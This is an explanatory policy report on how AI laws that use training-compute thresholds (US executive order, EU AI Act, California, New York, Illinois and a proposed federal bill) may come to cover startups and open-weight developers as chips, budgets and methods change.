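# How AI rules based on training compute may come to cover smaller developers, and why it is hard to predict whom they will cover

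## What compute thresholds are and which laws use them

A compute threshold is the amount of computation used in training above which an AI law covers a model or its developer. Developers above the threshold typically have to report serious accidents and publish an account of how they manage severe risks, and some places also require them to hire outside auditors. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 was the first government measure to use a compute threshold. The European Union followed in 2024 and California in 2025, and New York and Illinois have enacted laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, also uses a compute threshold.

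The legislators behind these laws had a few very large companies in mind. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said that it focuses only on "the handful of companies" building the most advanced AI, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The opening findings of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) include the aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". But most of the thresholds are fixed amounts of computation, which gets cheaper over time. A threshold that only a very large company could reach when a legislature chose it may later cover startups, non-profit labs and developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. People disagree about how soon that will happen and what lawmakers should do about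 it.

### Training compute and how to estimate it

A language model uses a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, to predict what comes next in a text. Training runs huge amounts of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly to make the predictions more accurate. Nearly all of this work consists of multiplying and adding numbers with fractional parts. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of these operations used to train it. 10^25 FLOP is ten trillion trillion operations, and 10^26 is ten times that. The American measures count "integer or floating-point operations", so they also include training done in whole-number arithmetic.

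The total is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which engineers state in operations per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled; in that comparison, the chip's speed corresponds to the car's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a processor common in AI data centres a few years ago. It can perform up to 312 trillion operations per second, so one chip running for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take roughly 10,000 such chips a year, and 10^25 about 1,000. Real training runs need more chips, because each spends part of its time waiting for data and for other chips.

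Anyone who knows the number of chips, their speed, the length of the run and the share of peak speed achieved can therefore estimate training compute by multiplying the four. The other common method needs no knowledge of the hardware:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token in training. Making the prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. In models that send each token through only part of the network, only the parameters the token uses count.

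Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024 with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule gives a training compute of 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is nearly four times the European Union's threshold for its most heavily regulated models, but only a little over a third of the threshold in the American laws. The rule approximates the compute used in the main training run, and laws differ on which later stages of training a developer must add to the total.

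### Why lawmakers chose to count operations

Legislators worry about what a model can do, such as help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer systems. Nobody can test a model for these abilities before it exists, but a developer can estimate the training compute before spending the money, because it has to buy or rent the chips and so knows roughly how many it will use and for how long. Heim and Koessler, both AI governance researchers, rest much of their case for compute thresholds on this point. They accept that capability tests and risk estimates would track danger better, but argue that these come too late or cost too much to be used for first sorting out which models need scrutiny.

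Outsiders can also check how much compute a developer used. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer used and for how long, and can confirm this without seeing the customer's code or data. A rule based on a developer's own judgement of its model's danger would be much harder to verify.

Training compute is related to a model's capability, but only loosely. Researchers have found that a model's error in predicting text falls in a regular way as training compute increases, provided the compute is split sensibly between a larger model and more data. They call these relationships scaling laws. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* stresses that practical abilities improve less smoothly. Early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, and performance then rose well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers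 attribute such jumps to how the tests are scored, since a nearly correct answer earns nothing. Either way, a regulator cannot tell from the compute figure alone whether a model has a particular dangerous skill.

The link between training compute and capability makes the threshold fairly hard to avoid. A developer that cuts its compute to stay under the threshold will generally end up with a weaker model if it uses the same methods. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that better methods weaken this safeguard over time, though they describe the change as gradual.

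Training compute also reflects how much money a developer has, and this argument for thresholds matters most to small developers. Training a frontier model costs many millions of dollars, so a high threshold covers organisations that can afford lawyers and safety staff, and spares universities and small firms without a written exemption. This protection weakens as computation gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler expect more developers with modest resources to reach a given threshold as hardware and training methods improve.

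For these reasons, neither work treats compute as a measure of danger. Heim and Koessler call it a "crude proxy" for capability and an even cruder one for large-scale harm. They want to use a threshold as a filter. Developers whose models cross it would have to notify a regulator and assess the model, and the results would determine which precautions they must take. Catching some harmless models is acceptable if a threshold triggers light duties but not if it triggers heavy ones, so a law's threshold is hard to interpret without knowing which duties it triggers.

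### The executive order and the European Union

Executive Order 14110 required companies to tell the federal government when they were training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. They also had to report how they protected the model's parameters from theft and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. The requirements applied to companies of any size. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but every American law described below uses its 10^26 threshold.

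The EU uses two compute thresholds in applying its AI Act. The lower one helps to decide whether a model is a "general-purpose AI model". The Act defines that category by the range of tasks a model can perform, and in guidelines of July 2025 the European Commission added an indicative figure of 10^23 FLOP for models that can generate text, speech, images or video. Because the figure is only indicative, a model trained above it for one narrow job, such as transcribing speech, can still fall outside the category. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

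Article 51 of the Act sets the higher threshold. If a general-purpose model's cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that it has "high-impact capabilities" and so belongs to the category of models with systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition, or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission may also add a model below the threshold to the category if its capabilities or reach justify it. Providers of models in the category must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the models and the hardware they run on.

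Neither European threshold depends on the developer's revenue. A ten-person company whose model passes 10^25 FLOP falls under the same presumption as Google. The higher threshold matters particularly to open-weight developers, because the Act exempts free and open-source models from documentation duties to regulators and downstream companies only until they enter the systemic-risk category. These obligations have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission can fine providers from 2 August 2026.

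### The three state laws

In 2024, California's governor vetoed Senator Scott Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, which used a compute threshold. Its successor, SB 53, also uses one. It became law in September 2025 and has applied since 1 January 2026. It classifies developers using two tests, one for the model and one for the company.

SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model, meaning one with broad training data and a wide range of uses, that took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train. The count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A "frontier developer" is a person who has trained or begun to train such a model and has used or intends to use that much computing power, so coverage can begin before the model is finished. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together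 with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. A startup controlled by a large company can therefore be "large" because of its parent's revenue.

Every frontier developer has some duties, and those above the $500 million revenue figure have heavier ones as well. For example, a startup with $40 million in revenue that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP must publish a short transparency report when it releases the model. The report must give the startup's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. The startup must also report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It must not make materially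 false statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against employees who report serious dangers.

Large frontier developers must also write, publish, follow and annually review a "frontier AI framework", which documents their procedures for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. Their transparency reports must summarise their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their own models internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a weapons attack or a model's escape from its developer's control.

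These definitions do not distinguish open-weight developers from other developers. California's law defines "deploy" as making a model available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which plainly includes publishing the parameters for download.

When the legislature first passed New York's RAISE Act in June 2025, it applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She objected in her memorandum that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI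 Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced the cost test with California's definitions, including the $500 million revenue threshold. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident in New York, compared with 15 days in California, and New York's Department of Financial Services has wide power to make further rules.

Illinois copied the same two definitions in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists the "persons" who can be developers, and the list includes individuals, partnerships and "any other nongovernmental organization", so a non-profit lab can be a frontier developer just as a company can. From 1 January 2028, large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing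 State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a client briefing from the law firm, describes this as the first such mandate in the United States. It gives the maximum penalty as $1 million in California, and as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones in New York and Illinois.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but divides developers into three tiers. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a "large" frontier developer must, together with its affiliates, have had both gross revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion over the preceding 36 months. A "very large" one must have had revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least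 $10 billion over the same period. Developers are reassessed on the first day of each month.

Developers in higher tiers would have heavier duties. Large developers would publish a framework, undergo a yearly audit, register with the Department of Commerce and pay fees to cover the cost of the register. Very large developers would also have to retain a federally licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether their precautions are good enough. The yearly audit would check only whether a developer has followed its own framework.

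The federal bill is somewhat stricter than the state laws for developers in its bottom tier. In California and Illinois, unauthorised access to a model's parameters counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury. The federal bill drops that condition, so a small developer would have to report a theft of its parameters within 72 hours even if nobody was harmed. Penalties run up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development or use of a frontier developer's model, regardless of the developer's size, if the Secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk.

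The bill would also bar states from imposing their own duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, but those laws stand for now. House leaders referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's tracking page, *US HB9925* (2026), listed no further action in early September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported later that month that no AI bill from the summer's committee work had reached the House floor.

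| Instrument | Compute threshold | Company-size test | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US) | More than 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Notify the government, report on security, share red-team results | No longer in force; revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP (indicative) | None | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | In application since August 2025 |
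| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | More than 10^25 FLOP (rebuttable presumption) | None | The above, plus notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security | In application since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Over $500 million revenue in the preceding year, for heavier duties | All: transparency report, incident reports. Large: safety framework, risk summaries | In force since 1 January 2026 |
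| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 operations | Same as California | Close to California's, with 72-hour incident reports; large developers also register | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | Same as California | Close to New York's; large developers also need a yearly independent audit | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027, framework and audit duties from 2028 |
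| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | More than 10^26 operations | Large: over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months. Very large: over $5 billion and at least $10 billion | All: transparency report, incident reports. Large: framework, audit, registration. Very large: licensed verifier | Bill; in committee at last report, September 2026 |

Latham & Watkins advise developers that are still below these thresholds to track their own growth, since the duties begin once a company or its model crosses one. A developer can also cross a compute threshold without increasing its budget, because the same money can buy more operations each year as chips improve, while the figures in the laws stay fixed until an official or a legislature changes them. The California Legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may also pose catastrophic risks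 in future, and that further legislation may then be needed. Both possibilities depend on which developers the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds cover as computation gets cheaper.

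## Why a fixed threshold reaches more developers over time

More developers are becoming able to train advanced AI for three reasons. Chips improve, so a dollar buys more operations. Developers raise more money, so they can buy more operations even at the same price. Training methods improve, so a model needs fewer operations to reach a given level of ability. Only the first two changes enable more developers to train models above a fixed threshold, but better methods make the models below it more capable.

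Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the path from money to ability as a chain with two links:

training compute = f_h(money spent)

performance = f_a(training compute)

Here f_h stands for hardware price-performance, the number of operations a dollar buys, and f_a for algorithmic efficiency, the performance that a given number of operations yields. A compute threshold applies to the number of operations, the middle quantity in the chain. This number grows when a developer spends more or when f_h improves, but not when f_a improves, which raises only performance. A developer that can afford 5 × 10^24 operations therefore remains below the European Union's threshold of 10^25 however good its methods become, even if its model matches older ones that needed several times as much compute.

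### What it costs to cross a threshold

Suppose a developer rents chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second. Nvidia's H100, a standard training chip since its launch in 2022, is about that fast. Assume that waiting time holds them to 40% of the peak, or 4 × 10^14 operations per second. At a rent of $2 per chip per hour, a run of 10^25 FLOP works out as follows:

10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds

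2.5 × 10^10 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 6.9 million chip-hours

6.9 million × $2 ≈ $14 million

The developer could use about 2,900 chips for 100 days, or about 800 for a year. A run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the American laws, needs ten times as many chip-hours and costs about $139 million. The cost rises in proportion to the rental price of chips and falls as the developer gets closer to their peak speed. A developer that achieved only 30% of peak speed would pay a third more, or about $18.5 million for the smaller run.

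Suppose the price of an operation falls by 30% a year. After five years it is 0.7^5, or about 17%, of its original level. The same two runs then cost about $2.3 million and $23 million, while the thresholds in the laws have not changed.

The 30% figure is close to the historical trend. Pilz and colleagues report that the price-performance of AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, so the price of an operation fell by about 29% a year. At that pace, the price falls tenfold in about six and a half years, and a training run of 10^26 FLOP would then cost what a run of 10^25 FLOP costs now.

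Chipmakers also made operations cheaper by simplifying the arithmetic. Many AI chips can work with numbers that have fewer digits, which takes less circuitry and time. Pilz and colleagues note that this kind of specialisation raised price-performance by up to a further factor of ten. The American laws count operations regardless of precision, so a developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can perform more operations for the same money, and all of them count towards the threshold.

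All these sums cover only the final training run, and a developer spends much more than that on a competitive model. It first trains many smaller models to choose a design and a mix of data, abandons some attempts, and pays researchers and engineers throughout. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, put the final run of a leading model at tens of millions of dollars and the full cost, including earlier runs and experiments, at around $100 million. The larger figure relies on a remark about GPT-4 by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who did not say which costs he was counting.

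The rental bill is therefore the least a developer must spend to cross a threshold, and most developers that cross will have spent several times as much. But a model can cross a threshold even if it performs poorly. Pilz and colleagues point out that large training runs are hard to engineer and that access to compute does not guarantee a powerful model. An inexperienced team could spend $14 million on a mediocre general-purpose model and still fall under the EU's presumption of systemic risk, which it would have to rebut.

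### Rental prices rose in 2026

For a time, rents followed the historical trend. Silicon Data, a firm that tracks what customers pay for AI chips, publishes an index of H100 rents. The index fell from $3.06 an hour in September 2024 to $2.36 in June 2025, according to *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025). That is a drop of 23% in nine months, or about 29% a year.

Demand then outgrew supply, and the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers each month and also arranges some deals. It attributes the rise to the rapid spread of AI coding agents, image and video generation, and open-weight models, and to new funding for AI companies. The price of computer memory rose several-fold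 over the same period. Server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, which led some cloud companies to delay or cancel new data-centre capacity. By spring, customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

Rents were higher still in the autumn. An H100 cost $3.28 an hour in early September on Ornn, a trading platform for AI computing, up from $2.69 a month before, according to the Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). The price apparently rose because companies that could not get newer chips turned to older ones. In mid-October, an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026). The index had risen 4.6% in 30 days but fallen 1.8% in the latest week.

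The table applies these rents to the same two runs, still at 40% of peak speed.

| H100 price | Per chip-hour | Run of 10^25 FLOP | Run of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed above | $2.00 | $14 million | $139 million |
| One-year contracts, October 2025 (SemiAnalysis) | $1.70 | $12 million | $118 million |
| One-year contracts, March 2026 (SemiAnalysis) | $2.35 | $16 million | $163 million |
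| Ornn, September 2026 (정) | $3.28 | $23 million | $228 million |
| Completed rentals, October 2026 (EconoTimes) | $2.74 | $19 million | $190 million |
| Advertised rates, October 2026 (EconoTimes) | $3.53 | $25 million | $245 million |

The table's rows mix different kinds of price, so only the two SemiAnalysis figures can be compared over time. They show that the cost of crossing either threshold rose 38% in five months. In *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, Phillips (2026) also reported at the end of November that chip rents had risen during the year, while token prices, which customers pay to use a finished model, had plunged. Token prices fell because of cheaper open-source models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. This drop doesn't reduce what a developer pays for training.

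Newer chips offset only a little of the increase. On Ornn, Nvidia's B200 rented for $6.75 an hour in September, just over twice the price of an H100. The B200 is rated at about 2.3 times the H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic, so each operation cost roughly a tenth less on it.

The shortage may not last. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply, and Ornn's H100 price ranged from the mid-$2 range to above $3 within a single month. If rents start from October's $2.74 and fall by 30% a year, a run of 10^25 FLOP will cost about $3.2 million after five years and a run of 10^26 about $32 million. If rents instead stay flat for two years before falling at that rate, the costs after five years will be about twice as high, at $6.5 million and $65 million. Smaller developers would still cross the thresholds after such a pause,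 but later.

A small developer may also pay more than these averages, or find no chips at all. The largest AI companies sign four- or five-year contracts for tens of thousands of chips. Most other customers sign shorter contracts, and SemiAnalysis considers the market for one-year contracts the most sensitive to shortages, because large buyers also use them when they need more chips. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis had trouble finding even 64 H100s or H200s to rent, and half the providers it asked had sold out. A training run of 10^25 FLOP would take more than twelve years on 64 H100s.

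Two companies can also pay very different rates for identical computing capacity without knowing it, according to The Next Web's *AI compute becomes a tradable commodity on 5 October*. The commodities exchange CME Group planned to offer futures on the rental prices of H100 and B200 chips, subject to regulatory review. The futures prices would show what traders expect an hour of chip time to cost a year ahead, and so roughly what it will cost to cross a threshold.

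### Larger budgets

A developer with enough money can cross a threshold whatever chips cost. At the largest developers, higher spending has contributed more to the growth in training compute than cheaper hardware has. CNAS estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train the largest models was doubling about every seven months, and the cost of training them about every ten. Compute was therefore growing about 3.3-fold a year and spending about 2.3-fold, which leaves only about 1.4-fold a year from cheaper hardware.

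A startup that can spend $2 million on its final training run when 10^25 FLOP costs $14 million can afford about a seventh of the operations needed to reach that threshold. If its budget stays the same and the price of an operation falls by 30% a year, it will reach the threshold in about five and a half years. If prices stay the same and its budget doubles every ten months, as the largest developers' spending did, it will take a little over two years. With both trends, it will take about 20 months.

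Few small developers can increase their spending that steadily. Pilz and colleagues observe that large investors in compute have historically raised their spending much faster than everyone else. But startups tend to receive money in large, irregular amounts, and a single funding round can multiply a training budget at once. SemiAnalysis lists fundraising by newly founded AI labs, or "neolabs", among the causes of the chip shortage. At October's price for completed rentals, a company that raised a few hundred million dollars could pay for a training run above 10^26 FLOP before it had earned anything. It would then be a frontier developer under the California, New York and Illinois definitions, but would not have the revenue that triggers the heavier duties.

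Budgets are also much harder to forecast than chip prices. The price of an operation fell at a fairly regular rate for 15 years, and that trend applies to everyone who rents chips. But a startup's budget depends on whether investors believe in it that year. When chip rents are rising, as they were for much of 2026, new funding is the main way a developer can cross a fixed threshold.

### Better training methods

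Algorithmic efficiency has improved faster than hardware, although estimates of the rate vary widely. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, provide a recent estimate for language models. The researchers, from the research group Epoch AI and from Google DeepMind, which funded the work, first had to find a way to compare models across several years. Developers keep replacing old tests with harder ones, so an early model and a recent one have often taken no test in common. Ho and colleagues took 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests and fitted a statistical model that places every AI model and every test on a single scale. They then related each model's position on that scale to its training compute:

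capability = k × log(training compute) + b

In this equation k is the amount by which capability rises as compute grows, and b represents the quality of the methods. A higher b means that a developer needs less compute for the same capability. To estimate k, the researchers compared larger and smaller models within three generations of Meta's Llama family, since models of the same generation share the same methods and data. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

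e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

At this rate, a capability that requires 10^26 FLOP today will require about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. In two years, a model below both the American threshold and the EU's lower threshold for systemic risk could do what only models above the American threshold can do now.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Across the three generations, the estimate ranges from no improvement to a 50-fold reduction each year, mostly because k is hard to estimate from a dozen models. The central estimates are fivefold and fourfold a year for the first two generations of Llama, and 20-fold for Llama 3.1. The researchers distrust the Llama 3.1 result but saw no strong reason to exclude it. When they looked at the models with the most efficient methods instead of the most capable models, the central estimate was ninefold, with a range of 3 to 40. Progress may also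 be faster for large training runs than for small ones, but they did not have enough data to check.

In March 2024, CNAS projected that the cost of training a model to any given level of capability would fall about 1,000-fold within five years. Most of that fall came from better methods, which reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given capability but don't make a fixed number of operations cheaper. CNAS assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubled every eight to nine months, or grew about 2.5- to 2.8-fold a year, which compounds to about 100- to 180-fold over five years. On CNAS's growth rates for hardware, the cost of crossing a fixed compute threshold would fall only about sixfold over the same period.

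The newer estimate suggests that CNAS may have underestimated how quickly methods improve. At sixfold a year, algorithmic progress alone would produce a 1,000-fold reduction in a little under four years. But CNAS's rate is also well within Ho and colleagues' range, and hardware rents rose in 2026, contrary to the hardware half of the projection. Neither rate supports a firm five-year prediction. For thresholds, the more robust finding is that the compute needed for a given capability has been falling several times faster than the price of compute.

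That difference gives legislators reasons both to raise a threshold, as operations get cheaper and budgets grow, and to lower it, as methods improve. Lowering it quickly would bring in small developers much sooner. If a legislature cut a threshold of 10^26 by a factor of six each year to keep pace with better methods, and the price of an operation fell by 30% a year, the cost of crossing the threshold would drop from $139 million to about $1.9 million in two years. If the legislature left the threshold unchanged, the cost would drop to about $68 million.

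### Why the largest developers stay ahead

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of falling costs. The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less money to reach over time, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given amount of money buys more performance. Because this second effect benefits the biggest spenders too, falling costs do not by themselves close the gap between small and large developers.

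Older examples show the access effect. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard collection of images cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing for GPT-3, released in 2020. Two years later, the startup Mosaic said it could match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of the cost.

The performance effect means whoever spends most still tends to discover new abilities first. In the published version of their paper, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) illustrate this with three groups: large investors at the frontier, "secondary actors" such as smaller companies with substantial budgets, and individuals or academic groups that can afford little compute. The large investors are the first to train a model with a new ability, which the paper calls Capability X. As efficiency improves, the secondary actors gain X, and eventually so do the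 individuals and academic groups. By then the large investors have developed more advanced abilities. GPT-4, which the paper describes as probably the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, showed abilities in mathematics and coding that earlier models had lacked.

Ho and colleagues estimate that the most capable models improved by about 0.55 units a year on their capability scale, where the step from the original GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 1.05 units. A developer that never increased its training compute would still gain about 0.3 units a year from better methods, though the figure could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5. At 0.3 units a year, it would fall further behind the leaders, but its models would improve by as much as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 in about three and a half years, compared with about two at the frontier.

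The simple argument assumes that everyone's budget stays constant, that everyone can use the same improvements, and that developers rely only on models they train themselves. But large developers have raised their spending faster than others and keep some of their methods secret, which widens their lead. CNAS warned that smaller developers would catch up more slowly if the leading labs published less. When a leading developer releases a model's parameters, however, others can build on it without paying for the original training. A lead also matters less where extra performance has little practical use, as with programs that read handwritten digits, which have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s.

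Dangerous abilities should spread in the same order as useful ones. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, call the time between a leader's discovery of an ability and its reproduction by many smaller groups a "critical period", in which governments and companies can prepare defences. A fixed threshold works well at the start of that period, because the developers that make the discovery have the most compute, but badly at the end, when smaller developers can reproduce the ability without crossing the threshold. Suppose a leader has just found a dangerous ability in a model trained with exactly the threshold amount of compute, 10^26 operations, and a smaller developer has a constant budget that now buys a tenth of that. If each year methods improve sixfold and operations become 30% cheaper, the smaller developer can reproduce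 the ability after about 13 months but will not cross the threshold for about six and a half years. If methods stopped improving, which is the bottom of Ho and colleagues' range, it would reach both points at the same time.

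## The case that compute thresholds will burden startups and open-source developers

Startup investors object that if cheaper computing takes a small company over a compute threshold, the company would have to pay for compliance out of far less revenue than Google has. If compliance costs $2 million a year, it takes 0.02% of $10 billion in annual revenue but 5% of $40 million. Open-weight developers also worry because they cannot control what other people do with a model once its parameters are public. Both groups first pressed these objections hard in 2024, against SB 1047, state senator Scott Wiener's bill in California.

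### SB 1047

The version of SB 1047 that the California Senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered models trained with less compute if their developers could reasonably expect them to perform about as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Developers would have had to certify before training that a model would not have "hazardous capabilities". A new state agency, funded by fees and fines on developers, would have overseen them, and those that misrepresented a model to it would have risked prosecution for perjury.

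Anjney Midha (2024), a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* that it was a mistake to tie rules to "some fixed FLOP count or equivalent". He expected that as methods improved and computing costs fell, models trained with far less than 10^26 FLOP would match the abilities of a 10^26 model, and the threshold would "quickly expand to cover many more models" than those of the largest companies.

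The Senate's version of the bill had a clause on equivalent performance, so better methods would have widened its coverage even though they do not push a model over a fixed compute threshold. If methods improve sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a developer in 2026 could match a 2024 model trained with 10^26 FLOP using only about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP. That much compute costs about $5 million at October's rental prices, which many startups could afford.

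Midha's interviewer added a weaker argument, that an Apple Macintosh G4 from the 1990s would have counted as a national security threat under the bill's parameters. This confuses a computer's speed with the total operations in a training run. A G4 performed roughly a billion operations per second, so it would have needed about three billion years to reach the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. The G4 is a better example of how a fixed limit goes out of date. American export rules briefly classed it as a supercomputer in 1999 because ordinary computers had caught up with the rules' speed threshold.

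In June 2024, legislators removed the clause on equivalent performance and added a cost test. To be covered, a model now had to take more than 10^26 operations to train, at a cost of more than $100 million at average cloud computing prices when training began. Midha replied that the new test had "the same fundamental flaws" and asked whether the $100 million included data, researchers' salaries and earlier training runs, though the amended bill counted only the price of the computing.

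The cost test also meant that cheaper chips alone could never have brought a startup or other developer with a constant budget of less than $100 million under SB 1047. At October 2026 chip rental prices, a run just above 10^26 FLOP would have met both the compute test and the cost test. If the cost of that run falls to about $32 million in five years, a developer would have to use more than 3 × 10^26 FLOP to reach $100 million.

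Midha had a stronger point about open-weight models. He objected that the bill held developers responsible for misuse by people who had modified their models, and compared this to holding a carmaker liable for accidents in cars that drivers had altered. The final bill, which the legislature passed in August, made a downstream modifier responsible for a new covered model only if the modifier used at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million. This spared startups that adapt other companies' models, since that much compute cost about $57 million at October's prices. Below the threshold, the original developer's duties extended to the modified versions, so the publisher of an open-weight model was answerable even for versions it had never seen.

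The final bill was milder in other ways. It dropped the new agency and the perjury penalties, and it required developers to take "reasonable care", whereas Midha had said they would have to prove that nobody could misuse their models. Meta, the early-stage startup investor Y Combinator and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li had criticised the bill on behalf of startups, researchers or open-source developers.

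Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he shared the opponents' concern for innovation, but his main complaint about model size was that a law limited to the largest and most expensive models could give the public false confidence, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous or more so. Midha, by contrast, feared that the threshold would cover too many small developers.

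*Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the strictest state bills have failed while more modest ones close to industry practice have become law. California's SB 53, for example, imposes much lighter duties than the failed SB 1047. But SB 1047 had a cost test, which SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws lack. If a startup five years from now spends $32 million on a training run just above 10^26 FLOP, it will be a frontier developer under SB 53, though SB 1047 would have exempted it. Falling prices are therefore more likely to bring small developers under the current laws than under SB 1047, which startups helped to defeat.

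### Compute as a cost

The policy writer Dean Ball made a broader argument in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 article in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He starts from the political scientist James C. Scott's idea that governments impose simple measures on a complicated world to administer it, as France did when it standardised weights and measures after the Revolution. Compute appealed to lawmakers as a simple measure of AI, but Ball thinks it will not last as one because developers pay for every operation and would rather use fewer.

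He contrasts this with banking, where the Dodd-Frank Act, which the US Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis, regulates large banks more strictly than small ones. Ball concedes that this gives banks some bad incentives, but companies generally want to grow, and a bank that grows will eventually face the stricter rules. An AI developer, by contrast, would cut its use of compute even without a law, and a compute threshold gives it one more reason to do so.

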